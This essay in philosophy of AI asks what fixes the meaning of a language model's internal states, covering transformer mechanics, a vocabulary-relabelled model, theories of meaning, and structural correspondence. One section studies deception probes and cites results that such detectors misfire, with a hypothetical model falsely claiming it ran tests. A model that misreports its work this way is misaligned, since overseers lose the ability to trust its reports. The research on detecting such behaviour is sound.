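# What fixes the meaning of a language model's internal states: internal representations or the words attached to them

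## Internal states, their meanings and their labels

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers describe patterns in those numbers in everyday words. They say that one pattern "represents Spanish", that another "is fear", and that another shows that the model takes its situation to be a test. These descriptions raise the old philosophical question of what gives an internal state its particular meaning, if it means anything at all. Its meaning might depend on its relations to other states, its role in the computation, the training and the language community behind the model, or the words that the model or its observers attach to it. Philosophers have long disputed a related question about people, namely whether words get their meaning from thoughts or thoughts get theirs from a shared language.

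### From text to numbers and back

Before a language model processes text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that training then adjusts the network so that it gives good probabilities for the next token, given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get the highest probability.

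*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out what has become the usual picture of the transformer, the dominant design for language models. The model looks up each token in an input table (the embedding matrix) with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The token's row is its first activation. An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer and one position in the text, and "internal state" here means an activation. The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

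Each layer then updates the list at every position. Its attention part carries information between positions. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". The rest of the layer works on each position separately. Both parts compute something from the current activation and add the result to it, so later layers can use what an earlier layer added unless one of them cancels it.

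After the last layer, the model uses an output table (the unembedding matrix), which again has one row per vocabulary item. It computes each item's score by multiplying the activation and the item's row entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the procedure again. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the activation at the first layer encodes little more than which token is present, while the one at the last layer yields the prediction after a single multiplication.

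Elhage and colleagues show that a model with the two tables but no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anything more sophisticated happens in the layers between the tables, which operate on lists of numbers rather than words.

### Vehicles, contents and directions

Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) takes this distinction from the philosopher Susan Hurley. The vehicle is the physical or computational carrier, and the content is what it represents. The letters g-i-f-t are one vehicle with two contents, a present in English and poison in German. In a language model, the vehicle is an activation, or some part or aspect of one.

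Elhage and colleagues point out that an engineer could rotate the whole space of a model's activations, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. This would change practically every number inside the model without changing its outputs, which is one reason why researchers usually look for content in directions in the space rather than in individual activation values.

An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each of its numbers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in this space, with the distance along it giving the feature's strength. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses a simple method to find such a direction. The average activation for arguments the model classifies as invalid is subtracted from the average for those it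 classifies as valid. The difference points from "invalid" towards "valid".

Researchers can also search without deciding in advance what to look for. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Either way, they can then try steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model runs and observing how the text changes.

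"Label" here means any words that people tie to such states. Some labels come from the model's ordinary output, such as the "Paris" that follows a question about France. Others come from what the model writes about its own workings, whether step-by-step reasoning or a report on its state. Researchers supply others, as when they name a direction "validity". Some labels are machine-written descriptions. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) describes a common procedure, in which a language model receives the passages where a feature is most active and writes a short phrase for what they share. A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activation more directly, by taking the activation itself as input.

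These labels differ in how they are causally related to the state. The activation helps produce the model's own words, while a researcher's name for a direction doesn't affect the model's computation unless someone relies on that name to train or steer the model.

### Evidence for a content and what fixes it

Much loose talk about what a model "represents" confuses evidence that an internal state has a certain content with what gives it that content. A birth certificate is good evidence of a person's birth date but does not determine it, whereas a registrar's words at a wedding, in the right circumstances, make the couple married. A probe, a steering experiment or a self-report may be excellent evidence of a state's content, but whether any of them fixes that content is a separate question.

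In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) trace part of the confusion to the word "representation". Machine-learning engineers use it for any internal encoding that helps a model with its task. This usage works well for them even without an account of what determines the encoding's content, but it causes problems when someone uses it to support a claim about what a model takes the world to be like.

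Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to illustrate what the usual tests can establish. To find out whether a state represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the number from the activation. If the probe succeeds, the state carries the information. The researchers then remove that information and leave the rest of the state in place. If the model starts to write "the keys is", it was using the information they removed.

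Carrying information is a weak condition for representation on its own. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. Adding the test for use helps a great deal, but in their later survey the same two philosophers hold that a genuine representation can be wrong, and that neither test determines which states would count as wrong.

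The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its classic form, the disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren retell with a dog and a horse. A brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, but also when the person sees a horse in bad light. The state might mean "dog", in which case the person made a mistake, or it might mean "dog or horse in bad light", in which case there was no mistake. A complete record of what triggers the state is consistent with both interpretations.

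Researchers might, for example, collect several hundred stories, half of them with a liar in the plot, find a direction in a model's internal states along which the stories about lies score high, and label it "deception". That direction might represent the word "deception" and related words, dishonesty as a topic, or the fact that a character is lying at that point in the story. It might also represent the model's own lying, which is what a safety team would want to detect.

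Testing the direction on more texts can narrow down the four readings. A recipe for a "deceptively simple" soup contains the word but no lie, and a legal handbook can discuss perjury at length without anyone in it lying. A story can include a lie without mentioning lying, as when a boy with jam on his chin tells his mother that he has not been near the kitchen. A model can also tell a user that it ran some tests when its log records none. If the direction responds to the boy's and the model's false claims but not to the recipe or the handbook, two of the four readings look poor.

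Real detectors can respond to things other than what their labels name. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a standard deception probe flagged harmless fiction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many such probes track things like obedience to instructions instead of truth.

Suppose the direction passes all the tests but also occasionally responds to an honest mistake. Those responses could be false alarms, or the direction could have meant "false statement" all along. Testing it on another hundred stories won't settle the question, because we have no standard for calling a response an error. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reach a similar point from the practical side in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher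 has to make claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which they call difficult in the best case and possibly underdetermined in the worst. Difficulty would mean that there is a fact but the evidence for it is hard to get, while underdetermination would mean that nothing has fixed the content.

### The relabelled model

To tell theories of content apart, it helps to have a case in which the inside of a model stays the same while its words change. The structure of a transformer makes such a case easy to build. Let p be a permutation of the vocabulary, that is, a rule that exchanges every token for another, with no two tokens going to the same place. Write E(x) for the row of token x in the input table and U(x) for its row in the output table. Now make a copy of the model with new tables E′ and U′, such that

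E′(p(x)) = E(x) and U′(p(x)) = U(x),

and leave every other weight alone. Give the original a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and give the copy the same text in cipher, p(x₁), p(x₂), …, p(xₙ).

At the first position the copy looks up E′(p(x₁)), which is just E(x₁), and likewise at every other position. Both models therefore start from the same numbers. The layers operate on lists of numbers and their positions and have no access to the identity of a token, so the activations agree after the first layer, hence after the next one, and so on to the last. Call the final activation h. The copy's score for the token p(y) is U′(p(y)) · h, which equals U(y) · h, the original's score for y. The softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary, and that sum has the same terms in a different order. So

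P′(p(y) | p(x₁), …, p(xₙ)) = P(y | x₁, …, xₙ).

The copy is exactly as likely to continue with p(y) as the original is to continue with y, and the same argument applies to each later token.

Sahasrabudhe (2025) states the result as a lemma and sketches a proof in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*, as a step toward a different claim about text in reverse order. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) proves a broader theorem that also covers reordering the activation's entries and the attention heads.

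Suppose p turns "The capital of France is" into "Mud spoon under gravel by", and "Paris" into "turnip". The original model completes the first phrase with "Paris", the copy completes the second with "turnip", and their activations are identical at every layer. Any direction that researchers find in one model is also in the other, and steering along it has the same effect, except that the copy's output tokens are swapped according to p. A verbalizer that receives only the activation has no information about which model it came from, so it must describe both alike, while the two models' own outputs and self-reports differ in every token. Labels that usually agree can therefore differ, and a theory on which labels fix content has to specify which labels do so.

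So far, an engineer has made the copy by editing two tables. A more natural variant is a copy trained from the start on enciphered text. Suppose two untrained networks are identical except that p has shuffled the rows of one network's tables. The unshuffled network trains on English, and the shuffled one trains on the same text in cipher, in the same order. Their predictions correspond, and so do their errors, so training makes corresponding changes to their weights and the networks still match after each step. Engineers initially fill the tables with random numbers, so the shuffled starting point is as likely as the unshuffled one.

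*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) uses a step-by-step argument of this type for simple networks trained with the standard methods. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves a related theorem for a simplified transformer. If relabelling the vocabulary doesn't change the starting weights, the same is true of the weights at every later point in idealized training.

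Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained small models on simple English stories in which he had replaced every content word, one for one, with a made-up word. Function words kept their usual forms. He then measured how well the models' activations predicted people's brain responses to sentences. The average correlation was 0.107 for models trained on the intact text and 0.115 for models trained on the relabelled text, with three training runs of each. Parra warns that similar scores do not prove the models equivalent, but the scores gave no sign that the predictions depended much on the familiar forms of the content words.

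The match holds between two separate networks that each have one vocabulary, but it need not hold inside a single network trained on both. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) reports on models trained on two "cloned" copies of English. When the copies had equal shares of the data, matching sentences pulled the weights in nearly unrelated directions, with an average similarity of 0.07. The average similarity was 0.53 when the split was 90 to 10. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) goes further by giving tokens new identities in every sequence, so no token keeps a fixed role from one text to the next.

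The other variant makes a much smaller change, swapping only "hot" and "cold" in a finished English model, at both input and output. The derivation covers this case too, since p may leave all other tokens unchanged. But the people using this copy write ordinary English, not its cipher. If someone types "Is fire hot or cold?", the copy's internal numbers are the ones the original would have for "Is fire cold or hot?" The original would answer "hot", so the copy prints "cold". If asked for a story, the copy may describe soup so cold that it burned someone's tongue.

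On a pure structure view, the content of a state depends only on its relations to the model's other states. Those relations are the same in the original and both copies, so the contents must be the same. The copy trained on cipher would therefore have a state about Paris, even though it writes "turnip". The hot-and-cold copy would represent fire as hot but use the wrong word for heat.

On a pure label view, a state means whatever the attached words mean, so applying the view requires an account of what those words mean. If the labels are the copy's own words and they keep their English meanings, the cipher-trained copy has a state about turnips where the original has one about Paris, and most of its states are nonsense. If the words instead get their meanings from their use in the enciphered texts, "turnip" is that language's name for Paris, and the two models' states have the same content.

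A defender of the pure label view has fewer possible replies in the case of hot and cold, because the copy is writing English to English speakers, for whom "cold" means cold. The defender has to conclude that the copy represents fire as cold, and that an engineer reversed the content of its states by swapping two rows in each table, without changing any weights in the layers between. People who think that training fixes content could judge the two variants differently, because the cipher-trained copy learned its words from the only texts it ever saw, while an engineer swapped the other copy's words after training.

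## Whether thought comes before language

The claim that thought comes before language can mean three things. It can mean that thoughts explain what words mean. On this reading, the word "horse" is about horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses, and those thoughts don't get their content from the word. It can also mean that children have thoughts before they have words. Or it can mean that thinking can happen without words, as when a chess player sees a checkmate and says nothing, even to herself.

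These claims are largely independent. A child might think before she can speak and still need a public language to think about debts or Tuesdays. Someone who acquired all her concepts from a language might still use them after losing her speech to a stroke. Facts about infants and patients therefore do not by themselves settle the claim about explanation, the one relevant to what fixes a state's content.

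In *The Primacy of the Intentional* (1984), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm defended the view that thought comes before language. On this view, the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. He ascribed the opposite view to most philosophers of language of his day, who held that people can think about horses only by using some word, perhaps silently, that already refers to them.

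### Words as expressions of thought

The best-known version of the thought-first view goes back to the British philosopher Paul Grice, who distinguished natural from nonnatural meaning in *Meaning* (1957). A patient's spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, and Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is wrong about that, and he called this nonnatural meaning. A direction in a language model that merely correlates with lies in the text has at best natural meaning, so it cannot be wrong.

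Grice then asked how the bell's meaning differs from the spots'. He concluded that a person means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Learned association is not enough. People put on tail coats before a dance, and onlookers draw the right conclusion, but putting on a tail coat does not mean "I am going to a dance". Intending to produce a belief is not enough either. Suppose a man shows Mr. X a photograph of Mrs. X being too familiar with someone else. The photograph would have made Mr. X suspicious even if he had found it by accident. If the man draws the scene instead, the drawing will have that effect only if Mr. X realises that the man is trying to tell him something. On Grice's account, what a word means in general depends, roughly, on what people intend to bring about with it.

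David Lewis explained in "Languages and Language" (1975) how attitudes such as beliefs and preferences could determine which language a population shares. Considered abstractly, a language is a function L that assigns meanings to strings of sounds or marks. There are infinitely many such functions, including one that matches English except that it swaps the meanings of "hot" and "cold", and mathematically it is as good as English. A population uses L when its members have a convention of trying to say only what is true in L and of believing what others say in L. A convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to do the same, although a different regularity would have served as well.

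In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued that thinking is computation over mental symbols with their own grammar, and that public words get their meanings from these symbols. His main argument is that learning a word requires already being able to represent what it applies to. To learn the French word "chien", a child has to work out that it applies to dogs, which she can do only if she can already represent dogs. The same is true of words in a first language, so a child must be able to represent things before she learns any language.

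This is probably the strongest argument that thought comes before language, but it led Fodor to conclude that the concepts behind most ordinary words are innate, and few people can believe that of "carburettor". A critic can also deny that learning a first word means testing a hypothesis about it. Perhaps adults train a child to say "dog" at the right moments, and the thought develops from that trained use.

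Even if the argument succeeds, it explains the meaning of words by the content of thoughts, and that content still needs explaining. Fodor knew this, since his disjunction problem, illustrated by a dog and a horse in bad light, is about mental symbols.

### Thought as modelled on speech

Wilfrid Sellars reversed the order in 1956 with a story about an imaginary prehistory, which *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* sets out premise by premise. The people in the story can talk about public objects and one another's behaviour, but they have no concept of an inner mental state. They can also talk about their own language, saying that "rot" means red or that a sentence is true. Later they learn to explain what they observe by positing things they cannot observe. One of them, Jones, notices that people act intelligently even when they are silent. He proposes that intelligent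 behaviour, including speech, is caused by inner episodes, which he models on speech. These episodes are a kind of inner speech, and they have meanings because the speech they resemble has meanings.

Sellars claimed that we understand words first, and grasp what it is for a thought to be about red by extending what we know about the word "red". He did not deny that thoughts cause speech. Physicists similarly pictured gas molecules as tiny billiard balls without supposing that billiard balls cause gases.

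In a correspondence with Sellars published soon afterwards, Chisholm objected that thoughts would be about things even if nobody had ever spoken, whereas sounds and marks would be about nothing without thoughts. He added that if Jones's neighbours reflected on their statement that "rot" means red, they would find that it was partly about German speakers' thoughts. Sellars answered that English speakers learn from the statement only that "rot" does the same job in German as "red" does in English. As Tsuchiya observes in *Meaning and Intentionality*, both men denied that talk about thinking could be reduced to talk about behaviour, so they were closer than the letters suggest.

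The story of Jones shows how people could have acquired the concept of thought without looking inward, but not what gives thoughts their content. Similarly, people first learned about magnetism from its effects on iron filings, but the filings do not make anything magnetic. To answer Chisholm, Sellars also needed his claim that a thought has its content because of its functional role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, this was the first explicit functionalist account of such states.

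Robert Brandom developed Sellars's approach in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, someone who asserts something takes on a commitment that others may ask them to justify. Someone who says a ball is red is committed to its being coloured and is no longer entitled to call it green all over. A parrot that squawks "red" at exactly the right balls is not making a claim, because it has no such commitments. People keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to, a social practice Brandom calls "scorekeeping". He explains a sentence's meaning by how it changes the score.

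The best argument for this view starts from error. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below a thousand. Her past answers fit both ordinary addition and a rule that agrees with addition up to a thousand and then gives 5 every time. Her dispositions do not determine which rule she is following, because they include dispositions to make mistakes. Nothing about her in isolation seems to make one continuation correct, but other people can hold her to ordinary addition. This would provide a standard for calling a response an error, which the detector of deception lacked.

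Opponents reply that a community has only finitely many dispositions too. In bad light, a whole village might take a horse for a dog and be wrong. Brandom agrees that majority opinion doesn't settle what is true, since each participant can distinguish what is true from what everyone else takes to be true. But it is hard to see how people could draw this distinction, or treat a neighbour as committed to something, without already having thoughts.

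### Neither first

Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that only a creature that can interpret the speech of others has thoughts. He claimed that a believer must understand that beliefs can be mistaken, and so must have the concept of belief. He tied that concept to interpreting speech, where a hearer has to separate what a speaker holds true from what is true. But a creature could perhaps have a false belief without understanding that beliefs can be false. A dog that barks up an empty tree seems to have made a mistake, although it has no concept of a mistake. Davidson also asked whether a dog that knows its master is home knows that the president of the bank is home, if its master is the president. This example is a good reason to think that a dog's thoughts are less fine-grained than a speaker's, but not that it has none.

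Davidson held that neither thought nor speech can fully explain the other, though people often class him with the language-first philosophers because he made thought depend on speech. Which sentences a speaker holds true depends on both what she means and what she believes, so an interpreter has to work out the two together. The hot-and-cold copy of the English model either has a false belief about fire or uses "cold" to mean hot. An interpreter following Davidson's method favours the reading that makes a speaker mostly right, and so would take the copy's "cold" to mean hot, provided the copy has beliefs at all.

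One may object that this explains how an interpreter finds out what someone means, but not what makes them mean it. Davidson thought meaning is entirely public, so nothing about it remains to be settled once an interpreter has all the evidence. Anyone who rejects that assumption can accept his method and still ask whether thought or language comes first.

### An argument that models' outputs are meaningless

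Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, apply a thought-first view to language models. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models do not have intentions and beliefs of this kind.

It follows that what they produce has no literal meaning.

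The case for the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention determined what she said, not her audience's natural reading. Pronouns and words like "tall" work similarly. A boy of 130 centimetres is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being. The two philosophers then generalize with Lewis's point that any set of marks has infinitely many possible interpretations. Conventions select among them, but a speaker still has to pick out one set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English.

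They do not require speakers to think about conventions. The intention can be implicit, which means roughly that Sita has a concept of the mammal, that the concept corresponds to one use of "bat", and that a thought containing the concept explains why she spoke.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for the second premise. Tokenizers split text for efficiency, and the splits need not fall between units of meaning. The string "bat" gets the same vector whichever meaning is intended. A transformer can process amino acids or brain scans as readily as English, and nothing in its vectors indicates which of these it is processing. Training rewards predicting tokens, so if a model has implicit intentions at all, they are intentions to predict tokens. When Sita gives someone directions from Jackson Heights to New York University, she uses her beliefs about trains, whereas a model uses stored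 information about which tokens go together.

The outputs seem meaningful because readers treat them as if a competent speaker had written them, which gives them what the paper calls "ersatz" meaning. Readers would do the same with an ant's trail in the sand that happened to form an English sentence. This pretence is often useful because it can give readers true beliefs.

Externalist critics reply that a model's words inherit their reference from the community that wrote its training text, just as a student can refer to the mathematician Peano after reading one unreliable web page about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Saul Kripke's point that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Internalist critics hold that a word such as "and" gets its meaning from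 its role in inference, which a model can reproduce. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern of ones and zeros, so the pattern amounts to "and" only if what it connects already expresses propositions.

### Testing the two premises

The first premise is more plausible as a claim about ambiguity than as a claim about all meaning. Sita's intention selects one of two meanings that "bat" already has in English. It doesn't follow that the sentence would have no meaning without an intention. Grice gave the example of a traffic light. Its change to red means that the traffic is to stop, although it would be odd to say that the city corporation meant this by that particular change. He thought that the signal's meaning still had some connection to somebody's intentions, but the light itself need not have any.

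Developers similarly intend people to read a chatbot's output as English. That general intention could settle which language the output is in, but not which sense of "bat" it uses, and nobody decided in advance what each new sentence should mean. Still, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means even when a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by naming the bat. A critic who thinks that convention and context are enough to fix the meaning in that case will reject the premise.

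The second premise has weaker support. The claim about "bat" is true of the input table but not of the activations in later layers. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example of "play", which a transformer represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". So the state that leads a model to print "bat" can differ between a text about caves and one about cricket.

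Hattiangadi and Schoubye can fall back on a deeper argument. People could interpret the vectors in endlessly many ways, so a difference between two vectors is not by itself a difference between a mammal and a piece of sports equipment. But the same is true of patterns of firing neurons. If Sita's brain states nevertheless have definite contents, something must rule out the other interpretations, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to explain why it could not do so in a network.

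The other arguments have similar gaps. An untrained transformer is equally suited to English and amino acid sequences, but training on English gives it different weights than training on proteins would. The training objective does not determine which internal states the trained network uses to meet it, just as natural selection for reproduction produced people who think about more than reproduction. Finding out whether a model has anything like a memory of Jackson Heights requires experiments on its internal states, because a description of next-token prediction cannot answer the question.

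The paper's most interesting case, almost the reverse of the relabelled model, keeps the words and changes their meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language, English*, has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If the text keeps the same statistics, a model trained on it has the same weights and outputs, so its training was not sensitive to what the words meant. But the statistics depend partly on meaning. People write "the soup burned my tongue" because of what the words mean and what happened to them. If "soup" meant gravel, they would write it on different occasions and next to different sentences. Some reinterpretations may be systematic enough to leave the statistics unchanged, but most would change them considerably. The case therefore shows at most that text underdetermines meaning, not that models are insensitive to meaning altogether.

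### Why a richer representation might not help

Language-first philosophers can reach a similar verdict without making claims about what happens inside a model. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) builds on Brandom to argue that people do all the scorekeeping in a conversation with a chatbot. On this view, only people judge whether an output is correct, and an output has significance only once someone takes it up. Only people answer for the output, too. For example, a customer who relies on a chatbot's false promise of a refund complains to the company.

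Some researchers expect that models will understand more once they have better internal models of the world. Fenoglio discusses Yann LeCun, who wants networks to learn such models by predicting what they observe, and Ben Goertzel, who wants to combine networks with explicit symbols. Fenoglio thinks both make the same mistake, because a representation gets its content from its place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons and so cannot be what gives that practice its meaning. Better representations would not make a system a participant in that practice, just as improving a map does not make it a participant in its readers' conversation. LeCun's proposed systems keep only the information relevant to a task, as people do, but their designers set the task and so determine what is relevant.

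Fenoglio acknowledges that no test of capability could refute this. Anyone who takes on a commitment must hold a position among others who can challenge and sanction them, and he treats that position as a social standing, not an ability. He denies only that machines could acquire this standing on their own, and leaves open whether future institutions could give it to them.

This is a persuasive account of who is responsible for a chatbot's statements, but as an account of internal content it depends on Brandom's order of explanation. Suppose a model plans a route through a city, and steering one of its states makes it avoid a certain bridge. Whether that state was about the bridge is a separate question from whether the model can owe anyone an apology for a wrong turn. Fenoglio can reply that engineers supplied the description "bridge", and that without such readers there is only cause and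 effect. A thought-first philosopher will answer that the engineers discovered what the state was about. The example cannot settle the disagreement, because each side interprets it using a prior view of where content comes from.

### Why thought-first philosophers can disagree about models

On the thought-first view, the meaning of a model's words would have to come from its thoughts, but the view leaves open whether the model has any. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it has none of the right kind. Yet they describe implicit beliefs as systems of internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those things. Someone who accepts that description, and thinks experiments have found such units in language models, could agree with their first premise and still conclude that models mean what they write.

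Other thought-first theories have different requirements. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the neural networks popular at the time lacked the structured symbols that thought requires. Someone who believes that transformers have learned such structure can accept Fodor's theory without applying that conclusion to them. Lewis held that a person's beliefs and desires are, roughly, the ones that make the best sense of what the person does. A capable model might come closer to meeting that standard. Chisholm's would be harder to meet, because he thought the basic form of belief was attributing a property to oneself. On his account, a model that could not think of itself could not think of Paris either.

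The same question remains open for the relabelled model, the copy trained on cipher. If it has a thought where the original has one about Paris, then on the thought-first view "turnip" expresses that thought. Whether the thought is about Paris depends on what gives thoughts their content, and the two models have all the same relations among their internal states.

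## Whether the relations among states fix their meaning

If the relations among internal states fix their meaning, the relabelled model has a state about Paris even though it prints "turnip". This view relies on structural correspondence, a match between the relations among a system's internal states and the relations among the things they stand for.

A road map works this way. The distances between its dots correspond to the distances between towns, so a reader can tell that Leeds is nearer to York than to London. The relation on paper can also differ in kind from the relation it stands for. For example, a diagram of a group of people can use a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other.

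The mathematician Max Newman used that example to define the idea precisely. A set A with a relation R has the same structure as a set B with a relation S if someone can pair their members one to one so that two members of A stand in R exactly when their partners in B stand in S. Most matches in brains and networks are approximate, so researchers usually measure how close the match is.

### Why structure looks promising

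Brains seem to contain maps too. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the brain can run this network while the rat stays still to find the shortest route to a goal. If the connections between cells didn't match the layout of the locations, the rat would choose bad routes. The match helps explain how the rat finds good ones, which is a good reason to say that the cells represent places.

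Language models contain similar patterns. Williams cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared three models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional colour space. Although the models had learned only from text, words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

Different networks also seem to develop similar geometry. To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether pairs of inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues found that this agreement grew as models became larger and better, even between image models and text models. Their "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Landau and Keren examine, is that the models are all approximating the structure of one underlying reality.

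Some of that agreement may be accidental. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models offer more opportunities for chance matches. When Gröger's group corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though more local similarities remained. Landau and Keren add that even a genuine match between two models would not settle what either represents, because Fodor's disjunction problem arises for both.

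### Newman's objection

Newman was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Russell thought we can infer, for example, that the causes of high and low notes form a series, but not what those causes are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman objected that this would leave us knowing almost nothing, because any collection with enough members can have any structure.

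For example, any nine pebbles can be given the structure of a family tree with nine people. We pair each pebble with a different person and say that one pebble "begets" another exactly when the first pebble's person is a parent of the second's. In logic a relation is just a set of pairs (or of longer sequences), so this counts as a relation even though the pebbles have no parental connection. If we know only that some relation gives the pebbles this structure, we know only how many pebbles there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes how William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the objection in 1985, and how philosophers still disagree about the best answer.

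The same is true of activations. Suppose a model has fifty different activations for the names of fifty cities. Some relation among them matches the distances between the cities, and another matches the debts among fifty merchants. This would also be true of an untrained network. If just any correspondence were enough to fix content, every state would have almost every possible content.

Newman considered the proposal to exclude "fictitious" relations, whose only property is that they hold between the pairs someone has listed. His counterexample was a structure of four events named a, α, β and γ, in which the first is related to each of the other three. A fictitious relation that lists the pairs would produce this structure, but so would the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which is trivial but not fictitious. To rule out trivial relations too, his opponent would have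 to admit only "important" ones. Newman thought that nobody could judge a relation's importance while knowing only which things it relates.

Researchers can find out which relations among a network's states affect what it does, so most defenders of structural correspondence count only the relations that the system uses. Williams borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which neurons differ slightly in colour. Their shades might happen to match some pattern in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they don't represent that pattern. Similarly, a model's later layers may respond to how far an activation lies along some direction, but they don't respond to a relation that a philosopher has defined by listing pairs of states.

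This is a good answer to Newman, but it gives up the claim that bare structure fixes content, since it now matters what the states do. It also restricts only one side of the match. The relations that a model uses may still correspond equally well to several things outside it. (A similar problem arises when researchers match a network to an algorithm without restricting the mapping.)

### A compass without letters

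Suppose a model has four states at the corners of a square, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise, and its later layers respond to the distances between the states. Researchers suspect that the states stand for north, east, south and west, and that adjacent corners stand for adjacent directions.

There are 24 ways to assign four directions to four corners. The distances rule out 16 of these, because they would put opposite directions, such as north and south, on adjacent corners. The other eight readings, in the order of the corners, are:

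- N-E-S-W, E-S-W-N, S-W-N-E and W-N-E-S, which differ by rotation;
- N-W-S-E, W-S-E-N, S-E-N-W and E-N-W-S, which are their mirror images.

These eight readings correspond to the eight symmetries of a square. Each reading preserves every similarity, so the distances cannot determine whether corner 1 stands for north or west.

Now suppose something other than the distances fixes corner 1 as north. Two readings remain, N-E-S-W and N-W-S-E. Corner 3 is south in both, so fixing it too would add nothing. Fixing the adjacent corner 2 as east leaves one reading. The distances then settle the meanings of corners 3 and 4, but only because something else settled those of corners 1 and 2.

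Adding a relation that the model uses helps less than one might expect. Suppose the model has an operation that moves it from corner 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on around the square. If the operation stands for a right turn, only the first four readings are possible. But the operation's meaning must also be fixed. If it stands for a left turn, the four mirror images fit instead, so the whole system still has eight possible readings.

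The states might not even be about directions. In a footnote, Newman describes four people in a ring, each of whom knows exactly two of the others. That ring has the same structure as the square, as do the four seasons in order.

A defender can reply that the compass is unusually symmetrical. In a table of distances between all the cities of Europe, swapping any two cities would change some of the numbers. Once somebody has specified that the states are about European cities and that distance is the relation to match, only one assignment fits exactly. Relations could then fix much of the states' meaning, if the geometry inside real models is asymmetrical enough.

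### How far predictions fix the geometry

If relations among states fix content, it matters whether a model's behaviour fixes those relations. Let f(x) be the final activation for a text x, and g(y) the row for token y in the output table. The probability of y after x is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Now take any invertible matrix A. Replace each final activation f(x) by Af(x), and each output row g(y) by (A⁻¹)ᵀg(y), which is the inverse transpose of A applied to g(y). The new score for y is

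(Af(x)) · ((A⁻¹)ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀg(y) = f(x) · g(y).

Every score is the same as before, so every prediction is too.

The distances between activations can still change enough to alter which ones are nearest to each other. Suppose three texts have the final activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first activation is closer to the second than to the third. Now let A multiply the first coordinate of each activation by ten, and divide the first coordinate of each output row by ten to compensate. The activations become (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 2), so the first is now closer to the third. Someone who judged a state's meaning by its nearest neighbours would therefore give different answers for two models that respond identically to every text.

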